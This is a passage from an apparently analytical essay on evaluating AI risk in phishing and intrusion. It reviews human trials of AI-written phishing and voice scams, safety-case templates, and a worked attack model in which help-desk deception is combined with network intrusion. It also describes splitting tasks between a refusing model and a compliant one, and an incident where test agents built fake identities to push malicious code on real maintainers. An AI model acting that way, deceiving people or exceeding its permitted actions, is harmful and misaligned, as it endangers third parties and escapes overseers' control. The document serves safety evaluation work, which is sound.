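A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote the human personalised emails, spending seven minutes on each target and using the same information as the AI. Unlike in the 2024 trial, the person tailored every email too. Czybik and colleagues also used weaker AI, small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters that they could run on their own hardware, as an attacker might do to avoid detection by a commercial provider. In its summary, *AI Goes Phishing*, BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the trial, expects higher click rates from more powerful models, and from employees who have had no warning or training.

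The emails bypassed the university's spam filter, but this probably did little to make them look more effective than they were. When the researchers exposed 3,949 of their emails to the filter and the university's other automatic defences, only one was flagged.

The researcher spent almost 12 hours on 100 emails and got 24 clicks, while the AI's automated emails got 330 clicks at about three cents each. Heiding and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that researching and writing to one target took about 34 minutes by hand, while their tool did it for about four cents. An intruder who needs only one employee to make a mistake may well prefer thousands of adequate emails to a hundred excellent ones. AI's main contribution to written phishing may therefore be volume, which a comparison of click rates doesn't measure.

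### From a click to a password

In both of these trials, people who clicked landed on a survey or an explanation, so the researchers couldn't tell who would have entered a password. For *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues worked with the security team of a large American university, which sent simulated internal emails to 9,129 employees and recorded who clicked and who then entered data on the linked page. GPT-4 wrote about half of the emails, and a communications professional wrote the rest from the same instructions.

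| Apparent sender and subject | Clicked, GPT-4 | Clicked, human | Entered data, GPT-4 | Entered data, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, on professional development | 21.3% | 21.7% | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| The university, on a coming event | 10.3% | 6.7% | 4.2% | 2.5% |
| Unknown colleague, on a job offer | 4.8% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| All emails | 12.2% | 10.9% | 5.4% | 4.8% |

GPT-4 did about as well as the professional overall, and better with the event story. About 44% of the people who clicked went on to enter data, regardless of who wrote the email. But that share depended heavily on the story. With GPT-4's emails, it was about half when the message seemed to come from a supervisor and about a fifth when it offered a job. Converting a click rate from another trial into a rate of stolen passwords therefore requires knowing what the emails claimed.

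The sender and subject made far more difference than the writer, and the researchers chose these for both GPT-4 and the professional. They then lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personal detail and urgency. This isolates the effect of the writing, as intended, but leaves out a skilled fraudster's judgement in choosing a story. The scenario also assumes that the attacker has already taken over an employee's account, so it is closer to MITRE's Internal Spearphishing than to an attempt at initial access.

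There is less evidence on older people, who are frequent targets of fraud. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Twelve people, or 11%, clicked a link. Heiding and Lermen call them "compromised", but the trial didn't measure whether they would have given anything away, and it didn't include human-written emails for comparison.

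The 11% doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than students, because the emails came from shared templates and weren't tailored to each person's work. The models also can't be ranked by their clicks, because the numbers are too small (8 clicks from 91 emails for Meta's, none from 33 for OpenAI's) and the models wrote different emails.

Surveys are less direct evidence of real behaviour. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails, which the participants knew were fake. The emails had four levels of personal detail, ranging from the name of the participant's workplace to a colleague and a shared project. With each added level, the odds of someone saying they would click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. Among people who said they wouldn't click, those shown more detail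 were more likely to delete the email and less likely to report it, which in a real office would give the security team less warning.

Wrong or vague details made participants more suspicious. This may help explain why, in the German trial, the employees with the most information about them online were the least likely to click. Czybik and colleagues found that when their small models had a lot of material, the models tended to paraphrase it and lose the specific details. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants also rated AI-written emails as less suspicious when they found them more personal.

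### Calls and long conversations

An intruder on the phone has to answer questions and deal with doubts as they come up. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tests whether an AI system can carry out vishing, or phishing by voice, without human help. The system used a version of GPT-4 Turbo with a synthetic voice. Each of 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls, two of them harmless. In the other call, the AI posed as a business partner or a colleague and tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's login or social security number.

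Of the 240 participants, 124 (52%) gave the caller the information it asked for. The researchers had divided the participants into four groups of 60 with increasingly strong warnings, and the number who disclosed something fell from 46 to 35, then 23, then 20. Of the three kinds of information the caller asked for, the login is the most useful to an intruder. The caller got it from 35 of the 80 people it asked, including 6 of the 20 who had the strongest warning.

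Of the 116 people who disclosed nothing, 48 deflected the caller, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for the request by email. These are ordinary office procedures, and they worked whether or not the secretary had noticed anything wrong. A test of persuasion that leaves out such procedures would probably overstate how often a caller gets into a well-run company.

When the researchers revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of participants said they had realised this at once or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated that figure, but if it is right, at least a third of participants both recognised a machine and gave it sensitive information. Learning to spot an artificial voice may therefore protect people less than one would hope. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) studies how people perceive human and synthetic voices in the opening moments of scam calls, but the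 callers in its recordings don't ask for anything, so it can't show whether a fooled listener would reveal anything.

The call trial has two larger limitations. It had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI was better or worse than a practised fraudster. The participants also had little reason to be careful, because they were protecting invented data for an invented employer. In addition, the caller posed as IT support speaking to an employee, whereas the intruder in the payroll example poses as an employee speaking to someone in IT, who takes such calls all day and may have a checklist for them.

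*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studies a much longer deception, modelled on scams in which a stranger spends weeks winning someone's trust. Over seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and was instructed to deny being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI, compared with four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages.

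Installing an app at someone's request is closer to giving access than clicking a link is, and MITRE lists this kind of step under User Execution. But the sample was very small. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, who were less experienced than real scammers and may have been less motivated. The two partners also recommended different apps. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a real target can stop replying.

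The same research included interviews with 34 people who had worked inside scam operations, all of whom said that AI was part of their daily work. But the operations still left the final stage, getting the money, to their most experienced staff. Interviewees also said that fully automating the earlier conversations cost more than using trafficked workers. So these criminals valued AI mainly for translating, polishing messages and drafting replies.

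### A model in the victim's place

Trials with people are slow and need ethical approval, so they are hard to repeat for every new model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta's suite of security tests (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), replaced the human victim with another AI model. The victim model received an invented identity, including a job, interests and cultural background. The model under test then tried to win its trust and persuade it to do something unsafe, such as opening a malicious attachment.

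An AI judge scored 250 of these conversations for each model. Four people also graded ten per model, without knowing which model had written which, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). They gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. The judge's scores correlated closely with the human scores (0.89).

This design makes it easy to run many models through the same test, and it can probably identify one that repeats itself or can't hold a coherent conversation. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't estimate how many people would fall for the deception. The correlation shows that the judge and the graders agreed on which conversations looked persuasive, but not whether those conversations would have worked. Google DeepMind's manipulation study suggests that conversations that look persuasive may not sway more people, since the model there often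 swayed about as many people with manipulative instructions as without them.

A model playing the victim may also be more trusting or more suspicious than a real employee. It has no colleague to ask and no other callers waiting. If every attacking model faces the same unrealistic victim, their ranking may still be informative, but a low score is poor evidence that a model would fail to deceive people.

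### Whether technical tests would give warning

Meta ran hacking tests in the same suite, and the models ranked differently on hacking than on phishing. Llama 3 405B was the best of the models tested at exploiting flaws in small practice programs, 23% ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. But the AI judge rated both GPT-4 Turbo and the smaller Qwen 2 72B significantly more successful than Llama at phishing.

Meta also tested versions of Llama 3 without the usual safety training, so such training probably does not explain Llama's lower scores. If safety training lowered the scores of the other companies' models, their lead over Llama at phishing was larger than measured.

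Results from a few models from one year can't show how closely exploit and phishing abilities are related in general. Over several years the two have almost certainly risen together, because better models tend to be better at most things. Comparing a 2022 model with a 2026 model would therefore show a strong relationship even if exploit scores were a poor guide to phishing ability among models of the same generation. Developers need to compare models within a generation because they have to decide whether a particular new model is safe.

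The phishing trials give a stronger reason to doubt that models which fail technical hacking tests would also fail at written phishing. Czybik and colleagues didn't test their small models at hacking, but models that small are unlikely to be able to break into a well-defended system. The far larger Llama 3 405B failed at exploitation and at keeping its access in Meta's simulated ransomware attack. The small models still got more than twice as many clicks as generic phishing. One of them needed extra training on example emails that GPT-4o had written, but an attacker could do the same.

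AI systems also seem to have become capable of written phishing before they became capable of autonomous hacking. In the university trial, GPT-4 matched a communications professional at getting employees to enter data, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo was obtaining logins by phone in 2024. In the same year, Meta found that Llama 3 405B made little progress at autonomous hacking and gave human volunteers no significant advantage over a search engine. Claude found and exploited flaws with only brief human approval in the 2025 espionage campaign, and Astra reached OpenAI's Critical threshold in 2026. A developer that relied on exploit tests to detect the risk from phishing emails would have detected it at least a year late.

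However, the order in which AI systems acquired these skills depends partly on the standard used for each. Matching a professional writer's email is a much lower standard than finding unknown flaws in a hardened system. A fairer standard for persuasion might be matching an experienced caller who can get a trained help desk to reset an administrator's password, and none of these trials shows an AI system doing that. Phishing may have come first simply because some of it requires only fairly ordinary writing.

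There is much less evidence on whether models that are good at hacking are also good at phishing. None of the trials that recorded what people did used a model released in 2026, and the survey by Francia and colleagues also used an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's published evidence on Astra's hacking is all technical. Google has both cyber and manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro, but its manipulation studies didn't ask the model to impersonate anyone.

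Today's best hacking models very likely write emails at least as well as GPT-4, so a high technical score is a good reason to assume that a model can at least write competent phishing emails. The score is much weaker evidence of how well the model would do on a live call, where it has to keep up a false identity while someone checks it. The 2024 call trial doesn't settle how well current models would do on such calls, because it tested an old model and had no human callers for comparison.

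## Whether two findings of inability support one overall claim

Since exploit tests say little about how a model would do on a live call, a careful developer will want one finding on hacking and another on manipulation. Once it has both, it may reason like this:

1. The model is below the cyber threshold.
2. The model is below the manipulation threshold.
3. Therefore the model can't cause serious harm by intrusion, through any route or mix of routes.

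Two findings of inability don't by themselves support an overall claim of inability. A model might be mediocre at breaking into servers and harmless as a propagandist, yet persuasive enough on the phone to get a password and skilled enough with databases to use it. Whether the inference holds depends on how an attack combines the two skills and on what the evaluators measured.

### Google's acceptance rule

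Google draws one overall conclusion from separate findings when it accepts the risk from any model that reaches none of its capability levels. It also considers abilities that cut across domains, such as tool use and reasoning. But its Frontier Safety Framework describes no step at which assessors combine the cyber and manipulation results to judge what the model could do with both abilities.

The rule is partly defensible because Google sets its levels by starting from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. If one of those paths involves deceiving a help desk and then breaking into a hospital's records, the level should account for both deception and technical skill. Google's cyber level is worded broadly enough to cover such a path, so the rule is sound if the cyber assessment included mixed attacks, but not if it relied only on exploit tests.

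### The template by Goemans and colleagues

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out in full the kind of inability argument that the UK AI Security Institute summarises. They build the argument as a tree, in which each broad claim rests on narrower ones until test results can support them directly. From top to bottom, the developer claims that:

1. the system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk
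2. it poses no unacceptable risk in any single domain, such as cyber, weapons or loss of control
3. within cyber, it poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks or through novel ones, which the developer can only watch for after release
4. for conventional attacks, it gives no dangerous help in any of several risk models, each combining an attacker, a "harm vector" (a means of doing harm) and a target
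5. for each risk model, it scores below a set mark on proxy tasks
6. the evaluators ran those tasks properly and brought out the model's full ability.

Goemans and colleagues develop one branch in full. In their example, someone with technical training but little knowledge of security uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.

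The paper doesn't develop the branch of its argument that includes spear phishing. It lists spear phishing as a harm vector alongside malware development, and its glossary defines a spear phishing campaign as a type of cyberattack. It therefore places deception within cyberattacks, as the kill chain does, but gives no example of a task that would test it. A developer who copied only the worked example would have a safety case that covers only exploits.

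Each time a claim is split, the developer needs a side-claim that the pieces cover the whole. For risk domains, this is C1.X, which states that the developer has identified every major domain and that individually acceptable risks don't become unacceptable in total. Goemans and colleagues leave C1.X outside the scope of their template, and expect developers to support it with assessments by third parties, including governments, or with standard hazard analysis methods. In a footnote, they presume the same for the risk models within cyber.

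C1.X is the right place to look for problems, but its wording is about total risk. Several small risks can add up to a large one, as when a model causes a little harm through hacking and a little more through election interference. An assessor can check for that by adding up the risks. But this won't reveal a single attack that needs hacking for one step and deception for another, because neither domain's assessment includes that attack.

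Goemans and colleagues come closer to this problem further down the tree. One of their "defeaters", or reasons a claim might fail, is that scores within or between sets of tasks may not capture a model's full ability because of interaction effects. To address this, they suggest that outsiders validate the choice of tasks, or that evaluators follow a task standard. Outside validation would help if the reviewers asked for a task that combined skills, but reviewers who checked each set on its own could approve both and still miss the interaction.

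Moving deception to a separate safety case doesn't solve this either. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) proposes an inability argument for manipulation with its own tests. A developer can make this argument if the model consistently fails the tests or lacks prerequisites such as strategic planning. The paper is about AI systems that manipulate a developer's own employees, so help desks elsewhere are outside its scope. But even a developer with both this argument and a cyber one would still need a third argument about attacks that use both abilities.

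### Attacks that need both skills

The inference works best when every version of an attack requires both deception and technical skill. The emailed PDF that Lockheed Martin's team caught in 2009 required both, because someone had to open the file and the exploit inside had to work. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses a similar scenario, in which experts estimate the chance that the malware step succeeds given that spear phishing already has. Multiplying that estimate by the chance that the spear phishing succeeds gives the chance of completing both steps, which can't exceed either one. A model that can't do one of the steps can't complete the attack alone, however good it is at the other.

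"Alone" matters because most misuse involves a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraudster can talk a help desk into a reset 25% of the time but, once inside, finds and copies the database only 1% of the time. Working alone, the fraudster succeeds in 0.25% of attempts. With help from a model that can't deceive anyone but succeeds 30% of the time once inside, that rises to 7.5%. The theft becomes 30 times as likely, even though the model would have legitimately passed a manipulation test.

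In real cases, people and models have divided the work in this way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in 2025. It also mentions North Korean operatives with very little coding ability who use AI to keep engineering jobs at large American companies. Those operatives presumably do much of the deceiving themselves and depend on the model for the work that stops their employers becoming suspicious.

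Goemans and colleagues do allow for human partners, because they measure how much a model improves a person's performance. In a human uplift experiment, volunteers attempt the tasks with the model's help. But if the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, there is nobody to deceive, so a volunteer who is good at fraud can't use that skill.

The person being deceived can also supply what the model lacks. A help-desk worker already has the authority to reset passwords, and victims of ClickFix attacks run the attacker's commands on their own computers. A model too weak to write an exploit may not need one if it can persuade someone to install a program or turn off a protection. Evaluators should therefore be slow to conclude that an attack requires technical skill as well as deception.

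### The payroll company with numbers

Often the two skills are alternatives for at least part of an attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish three ways in which techniques can combine within a step:

- AND, where the attacker has to succeed at all of them
- OR, where one success is enough and the attacker can try them all
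- CHOICE, where one success is enough but the attacker can try only one.

The payroll intruder can get in through either the server or the help desk (an OR), but must then also find and copy the database (an AND). The numbers below are invented. Suppose an AI model has, in each attempt, a 2% chance of getting in by exploiting the server and a 20% chance of getting in by deceiving the help desk. Once in, it has a 30% chance of stealing the database. The developer requires more safeguards if the chance of a complete theft reaches 5%.

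| What the model may do | Calculation | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the server, then take the database | 0.02 × 0.30 | 0.6% |
| Deceive the help desk, with no technical work afterwards | 0.20 × 0 | 0% |
| Try both ways in, then take the database | (1 − 0.98 × 0.80) × 0.30 | 6.5% |

In the last row, the exploit fails 98% of the time and the call fails 80% of the time, so both fail 78.4% of the time. That leaves a 21.6% chance of getting in by at least one route, and 30% of 21.6% is about 6.5%.

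A cyber team that ran only the technical attack would report 0.6%. A manipulation team that counted only harm done by talking would report 0%, since a new password does no damage until someone uses it. Both results and their sum are well under the 5% threshold, but the model exceeds it. The cyber team multiplied the model's skill inside the network by its small chance of getting in through the server, but neither team multiplied that skill by the much larger chance of getting in through the help desk.

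The calculation assumes that the two ways in are independent, so the exploit's failure doesn't change the call's chance of working. That may well be untrue of real companies, since one that neglects its servers may also neglect its help desk, but it makes little difference here. If the exploit worked only when the call would have worked too, the chance of getting in would be 20% and the chance of theft 6%. If the two never worked on the same occasion, the figures would be 22% and 6.6%. An intruder who could try only one route would choose the call, which also gives a 6% chance of theft.

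A less certain assumption is that the model does equally well once inside, regardless of how it got in. A reset password might open only a junior employee's account, from which the database is hard to reach. If the model's success rate after entry fell below about 23%, the combined figure would drop below 5%. An evaluator therefore has to know how often each route works and what kind of access it provides.

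### When one skill helps the other

Measuring each step separately and multiplying the results would have revealed the danger in the payroll example. Even this method can fail when success at one step changes the chances of success at another.

An intruder might use a minor technical flaw to read the staff directory and some old support requests before phoning the help desk. They would then know the impersonated employee's manager, staff number and usual way of asking for help. The Marks & Spencer attacker had details of the person they were impersonating, though nobody has established where those details came from. Persuasion can also help the technical attack, as when a chatty employee reveals which version of the remote-access software the company runs.

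Suppose the model's calls succeed 20% of the time with stolen details but only 4% of the time without them. A manipulation team, which has no network to steal details from, would measure 4%. Putting that into the same formula gives (1 − 0.98 × 0.96) × 0.30, or about 1.8%. The true figure is 6.5%, but the evaluators would conclude that the model was safe because they had put the wrong success rate into the right formula.

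Murray and colleagues encountered this problem when they built quantitative models of nine kinds of attack. In one, criminals steal logins by phishing and sell them. Good reconnaissance helps the criminals choose a vulnerable industry and a story that its employees will believe. Murray and colleagues treated reconnaissance as certain to succeed and accounted for its quality by raising the chances that later steps would succeed. They acknowledge that treating each step as either a success or a failure hides other connections between steps, such as when a clumsy entry gives defenders a clue.

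The researchers criticise AI developers for looking at benchmark results in isolation and ignoring interactions between capabilities. But they couldn't find a suitable benchmark for social engineering, so they used scores on technical exercises to estimate a model's usefulness throughout an attack, including steps that rely on deception, which they call a limitation. Even in a serious attempt to model whole attacks, they had to infer skill at deceiving people from skill at hacking, an inference that the phishing trials give reason to doubt.

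Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for connecting such measurements. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point stands for something uncertain, such as whether the help desk resets the password, and each arrow shows that one point affects the chances of another. Evaluators attach probabilities to the arrows, and a new test result at one point changes the estimates at related points. In the payroll case, an arrow from "has stolen the staff directory" to "help desk resets the password" would represent the difference between a 4% and a 20% chance of a reset.

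They also object to strict yes-or-no thresholds. A developer can't combine a "no" from the cyber team and a "no" from the manipulation team into anything more informative, because the thresholds discard the numbers it would need to multiply. The network needs those numbers, and for deception they would often have to come from expert judgement. Even so, a developer that had to put a number on the link from one skill to the other would at least notice that it had never tested that link.

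### A limit that doesn't depend on persuasion

Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by starting the model inside. An intruder who steals the database from the company's systems must first get in, so:

chance of theft = chance of getting in × chance of theft once in

The chance of theft can't exceed the chance of theft once the attacker is inside, because the chance of getting in is at most 100%. Suppose evaluators give a model a working login, and it steals the database in 3% of attempts. The complete attack can then succeed at most 3% of the time, even if the model could persuade every help desk to let it in. This is the reasoning behind an assumed-breach test, in which the attacker starts with valid access.

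The 3% limit holds only if the login is at least as useful as any access the model could get by deception. If the login belongs to a junior employee, but the model could obtain an administrator's password in 10% of attempts and would succeed 40% of the time with it, that route alone gives a 4% chance of theft, which is above the limit. The evaluators should therefore start the test from the best access an attacker could plausibly get, or run it from several kinds of account and use the highest result.

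The test must also let the model keep deceiving people after it gets inside the network, for example by writing to the payroll team from a colleague's account. The limit doesn't apply to harm that needs no access to the network, such as persuading a clerk to email the database to an outsider or pay a false invoice. Those cases need a test of deception regardless of what the model can do inside a network.

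Finally, the 3% limit applies to one attempt on one company. A model at that limit that made independent attempts on 100 similar companies would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer worried about cheap, automated attacks has to account for the likely number of attempts when setting its limit. Murray and colleagues account for this in their models by multiplying the chance of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage per successful attack.

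Two findings of inability could also establish a limit if they showed that the model can't get in. The chance of getting in through either the server or the help desk is at most the sum of the two chances, whether or not they are independent. If the model had a 2% chance of getting in through the server, its chance of deceiving the help desk would have to be below 3% to guarantee a total under 5%. That would be hard for a manipulation test to show, and it is quite different from showing that the model can't swing an election.

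It would also cover only those two ways of getting in. An attacker might instead buy a stolen password, as in one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, or bribe an employee. A developer whose argument depends on how attackers get in has to list every way they could do so. If the argument depends on what attackers can do once inside, the developer only has to list the kinds of access they could gain, which is probably a shorter list and easier to check.

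### How sure the developer can be

The probabilities so far have been chances that an attack succeeds. A developer also has to ask how likely its findings are to be correct, which is a different kind of probability. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and is known to be right 95% of the time. That percentage describes how far to trust the forecast.

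Suppose the developer is 95% confident that the model is below the cyber threshold and 95% confident that it is below the manipulation threshold. The chance that at least one finding is wrong could be as high as 10%, so the developer's confidence that both are right could be as low as 90%. If the errors are independent, it is 90.25%. It reaches its maximum of 95% only if the findings are always right or wrong together.

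That confidence covers only the two findings. The overall claim also depends on the side-claim that two such findings are enough, which the payroll example gives good reason to doubt. If the developer were 80% confident in the side-claim, its guaranteed confidence in the whole argument would fall to 70%. More hacking exercises wouldn't help much, because the largest doubt is about the step from the findings to the conclusion.

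Barrett and colleagues applied this method, which they call the sum of doubts, to a small part of the template by Goemans and colleagues, on how quickly a developer would detect a novel attack and take its model offline. That part has seven components, and the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% confidence in the result. Multiplying the probabilities, as if the components were independent, gives almost the same requirement. Barrett and colleagues think such confidence would be extremely hard to achieve, and the full safety case has many more components.

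They acknowledge that the method penalizes developers for spelling out their assumptions. Every extra component lowers the total, so a developer that writes down C1.X appears less confident than one that leaves it unstated. The percentages are therefore more useful for finding the weakest part of an argument than for comparing different companies' safety cases.

Confidence in a claim rises when separate arguments support it. If the developer is 70% confident in the argument from two findings and 90% confident in one from an inside test, the chance that both fail is only 3%, provided that their flaws are unrelated. The flaws might well be related, since both arguments could fail if the evaluators did not bring out the model's full ability or if the model deliberately did badly.

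Barrett and colleagues give developers a checklist of possible flaws, including that separate safety cases might rest on incompatible assumptions. Here, the cyber team might leave phishing to the manipulation team, which might in turn leave intrusion to the cyber team. Both safety cases could still look complete to their own reviewers.

### Two safe models

The missing skill could also come from another AI model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an attacker who has a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that accepts them but often carries them out badly. The attacker gives the difficult parts that look innocent to the strong model and the easier, harmful parts to the weak one, and so doesn't have to get around the strong model's safeguards.

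In one of their experiments, models had to write useful programs containing a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. Neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone, even when the attacker divided the task into the same steps, so the gain came from combining the models. This was the largest gain in that experiment. The weaker model Mixtral 8x7B succeeded about 25% of the time alone and 31% with Opus.

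Jones and colleagues also tested political manipulation, in which a model chose posts to make particular users think less of a politician. The pair of models again did better than either model alone, and by a wider margin when the same posts had to influence two users at once. But GPT-4 simulated the users, so no real person read the posts. GPT-4 also judged the programs in the other experiment. They accept that the tasks were artificial, but argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for imperfect judging to explain. That seems reasonable for the programs, but less so for the posts, because a model's reaction is a poor substitute for a voter's.

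These results are only indirect evidence about inability, because the strong models failed by refusing, not because they lacked the skill. The weak model did lack the skill, but this mattered much less when the attacker could also use a stronger model. Jones and colleagues expect the same of models that differ in other ways, such as in their tools or specialities. An intruder could use one company's model to talk to the help desk and another's to search the network, even though each company might truthfully report that its own model couldn't carry out the theft.

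They conclude that developers should test combinations of models and keep doing so after release, because each new model creates new pairs. No developer can test every pair, but a developer could run its inside test with the best freely available models as assistants, and repeat the test when a much better one appears. An inability claim would then include a date and a description of what else an attacker could use at the time.

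### Margins, early warnings and easy attacks

Developers who rely on separate findings can reply that they leave a margin for error. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds, mainly because attackers may get more out of a model than evaluators did. A margin helps with that, since better prompting or extra training might raise a score moderately. It is much less reliable when an attack combines skills. In the payroll example, the technical result of 0.6% was already less than an eighth of the threshold.

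No margin on that result would be large enough. If the company repaired its server, the model's chance of getting in by exploit would fall to zero, and so would its score on the complete technical attack. The chance of theft through the help desk would still be 6%. Evaluators would do better to apply a margin to what the model can do after entry, where the original score was a worrying 30%.

Google's alert thresholds provide a different kind of protection, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and prepares a response. This protects against fast progress within a single domain, but a model could stay below the alert thresholds for both cyber and manipulation and still be dangerous when it combines the two capabilities.

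But a small change could make the alerts useful here. A model that is dangerous when it combines persuasion with hacking still needs some technical skill, and evaluators will see that skill if they record each stage of an attack separately. Google could use strong results on the stages after entry to trigger tests on combined attacks, even when the model does poorly on complete technical attacks. The framework allows this because Google can base its alert thresholds on expert judgement as well as test scores.

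The best reply comes from Goemans and colleagues' advice that evaluators test the easiest attacks first, so that they don't have to examine every possible mixture. This is a good argument when the model is weak at everything. If the model has a 1% chance of success at each of the three stages in the payroll example, the combined chance of theft is about 0.02%, and no plausible interaction would bring it near 5%.

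The easiest attack for a more capable model may be on neither team's list. At the payroll company, that attack is a phone call followed by a search for the database. Someone has to add it to the cyber list, along with a way to test both the call and the search.

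## Tests that join the technical and human parts of an attack

Searching a network is easier to test than deceiving someone by phone, because evaluators can build a practice network and see how far a model gets, while testing a call requires a person to answer it. A developer making a claim about the whole attack would want to know how well the model works inside a network, how often it can deceive its way in, and what it does when it is free to switch between the two. Evaluators have plenty of evidence about work inside networks, much less about getting in by deception, and almost none about attacks that combine them.

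### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which people practise attacks and evaluators test AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results for three ranges. In one of them, The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which is close to what the payroll intruder wants. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says this range has about 20 machines and the attack takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The steps include reconnaissance, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026).

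AISI published the results for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and those for its hardest range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Range | Network | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small and weakly defended | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
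| Cooling Tower | Small and undefended | Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls, and no route that AISI planted on purpose | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

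As of July 2026, AISI's ranges began at initial network access, so The Last Ones and Cooling Tower already work roughly as assumed-breach tests. However, The Last Ones includes stealing credentials, and an intruder who had deceived a help desk would already have some. A model that got stuck at that stage might get much further if it started with a working password.

AISI came closer to the payroll case when it tested models on a staging version of its own platform. The agent started with an ordinary user's access, and one model found a way to reach other users' data by chaining five steps. The attack cost less than £150 and needed no action from the victims.

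AISI describes these ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities, with no simulated staff for an agent to deceive. In July they also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI has said it will add active defences, but according to Thesis9 no security team was watching Zero Energy either.

Test ranges without defenders are quite good for showing that an agent can't carry out an attack, as long as the agent starts with access as good as deception could provide. An agent that fails when nobody is trying to stop it would probably also fail at a real company. An agent that succeeds on the range might still fail at the company if the security team notices it.

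Other evaluators start the attack earlier. The consultancy Booz Allen tests seven stages, including reconnaissance and initial access. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), its report, reports that a leading model can carry out the whole attack chain against a real network. Booz Allen defines initial access only as gaining a foothold, which could include deceiving an employee as well as exploiting a server.

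### An agent that tried to deceive real people

A July 2026 AISI test, in which an agent made fake profiles, combined hacking with deception, though AISI hadn't intended it to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, evaluators ran a cyber challenge 122 times with several models, giving agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

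In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. A maintainer spotted the code and refused it, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

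Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge within its rules, and AISI thinks this encouraged them to look for other ways. But an agent also behaved like this in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. A test that offers only the technical route will miss this behavior, which resembles what human attackers do when a defender closes one route and they try another.

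The incident is weak evidence about how well the agent deceives people, because its attempts failed, although AISI says several nearly succeeded. AISI also can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world.

AISI is now adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, which are sensible precautions but will also keep agents away from the only people they could have tried to deceive. Unless AISI adds simulated people, later models could get much better at deceiving people without AISI's range tests detecting it.

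### Google DeepMind's attack chains

The framework that Google DeepMind describes as covering every phase of an attack comes from Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Their method works as follows:

1. **Collect typical attacks.** The researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with data on other incidents, and chose seven typical attack chains. Phishing is first on their list, which also includes malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws.
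2. **Find the costly steps.** They used Mandiant's records to draw up a list of likely bottlenecks. Ten of Google's security experts then estimated how many days of work it would take to repeat the phases of 13 major attacks, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.
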